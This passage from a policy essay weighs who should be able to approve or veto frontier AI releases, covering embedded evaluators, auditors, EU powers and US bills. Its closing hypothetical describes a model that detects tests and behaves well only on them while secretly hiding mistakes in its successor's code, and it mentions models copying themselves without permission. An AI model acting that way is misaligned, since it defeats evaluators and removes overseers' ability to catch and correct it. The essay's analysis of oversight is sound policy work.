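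This arrangement makes the questioning less independent. The equivalent for the cremation forms would have been letting Shipman choose which relatives were questioned and then confirm what they had said. Some restriction is reasonable, because an employee may misremember or reveal a trade secret. But a reviewer could check the employee's memory against the records without asking management to endorse it.

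Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside reviewers, which would limit what the reviewers can learn. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

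In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

### Auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work as intended. They also agreed to designate an independent committee of the board to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

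The accord is one page long and can't be enforced in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It doesn't create a common auditor, so each company finds its own, and it doesn't prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't expressly give the auditor or the committee the power to stop a release. A committee that has to see problems fixed could reasonably insist on a delay, but a chief executive could just as reasonably promise to fix them after launch.

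When a company pays its own auditor, it creates a financial tie, which Gujarat removed by paying pollution auditors from a central pool. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would fail. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture would fit badly with that standard too, unless a firm its size can treat one client's business as unimportant.

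The fullest case for auditing is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues. They argue that publishing more information can't settle whether a developer's safety claims are true, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An auditor with secure access could examine those details and publish a verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a short examination of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They also expect audits to help good products, since customers hesitate to rely on systems they can't assess.

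Brundage's institute, AVERI, wants audits to be compulsory for all developers of the most advanced models, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Compulsory audits would not give auditors a veto. A company could still release its model immediately after a very poor audit, though it would have to explain that decision to customers, insurers and perhaps a jury.

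State bills have also mostly proposed certification or audits rather than required approval before release. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence in some lawsuits. A developer could still have released a model without one. With several certifiers competing for clients, the bill would also have needed a rule to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns independent audits rather than permission to release.

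### What governments can stop

The European Commission has the strongest power of any outside body over these releases, but it doesn't sign off on models before release. Under the EU AI Act, it can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers whose models could cause the most serious harm agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models before release. Most leading developers have signed the code, although Meta refused. Developers can skip outside testing if their model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable.

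Both exceptions are understandable. Retesting a trivial variant wastes scarce experts' time, and a developer can't hire suitable experts if there are none. But the developer makes the initial judgement that two models are similar, and a developer that offers a low fee and a week's access may find that nobody suitable applies.

In the United States, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

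Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, or 60 with an extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

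Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a much narrower power to block models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The disaster would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would also need to persuade a federal judge.

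The main difference between these bills is who bears the burden of proof. Gottheimer's would normally keep a model off the market until the developer had satisfied the NSA. Anthropic's would allow the release unless the government could prove an extreme danger, which it would probably have to do before the model had been used widely enough to produce the evidence. A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, with requirements that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

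None of the three has become law. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain because Trump remains president.

### A panel to decide whether AGI exists

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. They needed outside verification because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, among other rights, depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In April 2026, they revised their contract so that those payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, which seems to leave the panel with little or nothing to decide.

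The panel's role did not include approving releases, and a model could be dangerous without being AGI. It is still an interesting precedent, because two companies with billions at stake did not want the one claiming AGI to decide whether the claim was true. A panel that approved releases would need staff to test models as well as eminent members. Otherwise, it would rely on the developer's own report, as most approvers inside AI companies do.

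The table compares the main candidates.

| Possible holder of the second key | Who chooses and pays it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR has taken no payment for earlier reviews | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff see | No; publishes, with redactions |
| Transluce, inside OpenAI | OpenAI agrees the terms and approves staff; no payment | A handful of models, selected tests and records | No; reports to a board committee that can |
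| Auditor under the accord | The developer | Depends on the contract | No express power |
| European Commission | Public body, public money | Can demand documents and test models | Can restrict or recall, but gives no advance approval |
| NSA, under Gottheimer's bill | Public body, public money | Models, training information and safety tests | Yes, unless it misses the deadline |
| AGI panel | Microsoft and OpenAI, by contract | Never made public | No |

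### Should an outsider be able to refuse?

A reviewer who can only publish a report has to persuade somebody else to act, which is harder when the evidence is secret. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic redacted the reasons, the public would have to weigh an unexplained warning against a detailed company report. A reviewer with a veto could block the release based on the evidence it had seen, without having to persuade the public. This seems to be the best reason for a veto, and it gets stronger as developers have more to keep secret.

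Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight and that someone should examine powerful models before they reach users. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. The Trump administration instead prefers what the president calls "self-policing" because it regards AI as vital to the economy and to competition with other countries.

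A practical objection is that there aren't enough qualified people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something unreviewed. Gottheimer similarly argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This shortage is a good reason to require approval only for the few models that go well beyond anything already available. It is a weaker reason to have no veto at all, since the same six people already write reports that others rely on. The shortage also creates a common cause of failure. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect two companies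 that otherwise check their models separately.

Delay is a real cost too. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and each week of review is a week in which hospitals can't use it. A deadline limits this cost, but what happens when the reviewer misses it matters a great deal. Suppose the NSA wrongly passes 10% of bad models when it finishes a review, and finishes four reviews in five on time. If every unfinished case goes ahead, the share of bad models released is

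$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 28\%,$$

nearly three times as many. A developer with something to hide could also answer questions slowly and let the clock run out. Making silence count as refusal would fix that but would let an agency block a product by neglecting it. A better rule would stop the clock while the agency waits for answers, and allow only limited access if the agency itself is late.

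Gyges thinks the most likely reviewers are too close to the developers. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that similar ties would probably disqualify an accountant, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The complaint about revocation is the more serious one, and it supports a legal veto, which Anthropic couldn't revoke. Social ties are harder to deal with, because in a field this small a rule against them might exclude most of the people who understand the models. Rotating reviewers and assigning them by lot would at least stop a developer from choosing friends as its reviewers.

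A veto could also lead staff to treat evaluators as opponents. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, but staff might become more guarded if a careless remark could cancel a launch. Bank examiners work inside banks and have real powers, which suggests that the problem is manageable, though the law requires bank staff to answer them. Alternatively, the embedded team could investigate, and a separate body that reads its unredacted findings could hold the veto. Transluce's reports to OpenAI's board committee already work a little like this, except that the committee is part of OpenAI.

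If a careful company waits 60 days for approval while a rival that needs none launches at once, customers may move to the rival, and the public gains little. A law can solve this within a country by covering everyone who sells there, but it can't do much about a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. A veto can still be useful without covering every model. It does the most good when the model under review is ahead of all the others, because nobody can then get the same dangerous ability elsewhere.

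Some critics worry more about who controls approval than about the companies. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build advanced models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, also object to policies that restrict powerful models to a few developers. An approval office could favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, or a president could use it to punish a critic. Choosing the NSA adds another problem, because its work includes breaking into foreign computers and it would see each new hacking tool before the people who need to defend against it.

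These are good reasons to limit the veto, for instance by confining it to a short list of dangers, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal to a court. Anthropic's draft bill does this, though its limits are so strict that refusals would probably be very rare. The risk of abuse that remains has to be weighed against the present arrangement, in which a handful of chief executives hold the same power without having to give reasons to anyone.

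### What a release veto would not cover

A veto over public launches comes too late to prevent some of the worst accidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might also start running copies of itself without permission. To cover these dangers, a developer would need approval before giving a model powerful tools in training, and again before its own staff relied on it. Reviewers would then have many more decisions to make, most of them routine, and would have to be on site to make them quickly.

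Courts can act on internal accidents only after they happen. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Gottheimer's bill would require another review after a "substantial" modification, so someone would have to decide which modifications are substantial. Suppose an update counts as substantial if it raises a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge by five points or more. A developer could then make four three-point updates without another review, leaving the model 12 points above the approved version. Measuring each update against the last approved version would prevent this. Changes that add no knowledge can also matter, such as connecting the model to a laboratory's equipment or loosening a filter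 after customers complain.

Even the Commission's power to order a withdrawal achieves little once a developer has published a model's weights. Users can also strip out the safeguards, so a reviewer has to judge what the model could do after somebody has retrained it to remove them. It makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for this kind of release than for one the developer can switch off.

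### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that is unusually good at biology. Its filters are supposed to block questions about making dangerous viruses. A law requires an outside examiner to approve the release, and a public office chooses the examiner by lot and pays them a fixed fee. The examiner must test the model separately and record a conclusion before reading the developer's. If the examiner refuses to approve the release, the developer can't seek approval from anyone else.

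Suppose also that the filters have a weakness, and one disguised request in 200 gets through. The developer's staff honestly tried 50 such requests and saw no failure, which will happen 78% of the time. The examiner tries 600. The chance of at least one getting through is

$$1 - 0.995^{600} \approx 95\%.$$

The examiner gets a dangerous answer, confirms with the unfiltered model that it wasn't a lucky guess, and refuses to approve the release. The rule works as intended here, and each part contributes. A reviewer who only read the company's report would have seen 50 successful refusals, and an examiner chosen by the company might also have stopped at 50. If the developer could try three equally thorough examiners whose errors were independent, the chance that at least one would miss the weakness would rise from 5% to 14%.

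The developer now repairs the filter and returns to the same examiner, as the rule allows. If the examiner repeats the 600 requests, the model may pass because engineers blocked the particular wording that got past the filter the first time. The second round needs new requests, and the examiner shouldn't reveal all of them afterwards.

The same model has another fault that the examiner is much less likely to find. When it helps write software for the next model, it hides its mistakes in one task out of 200. The examiner sets 600 programming tasks, but the model recognises 540 of them as tests and behaves well on those. Only the other 60 can reveal the fault, so the chance of seeing it falls to about 26%, whether or not the examiner is drawn by lot.

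Even a refusal would come too late to prevent all the harm from this fault. The developer's staff had used the model for two months before applying for approval, and some of its hidden mistakes are already in its successor's code. One engineer noticed something strange in the second week and told her manager, who left it out of the file. She would have told the examiner too, but the law didn't require the examiner to question anyone, and nobody contacted her.
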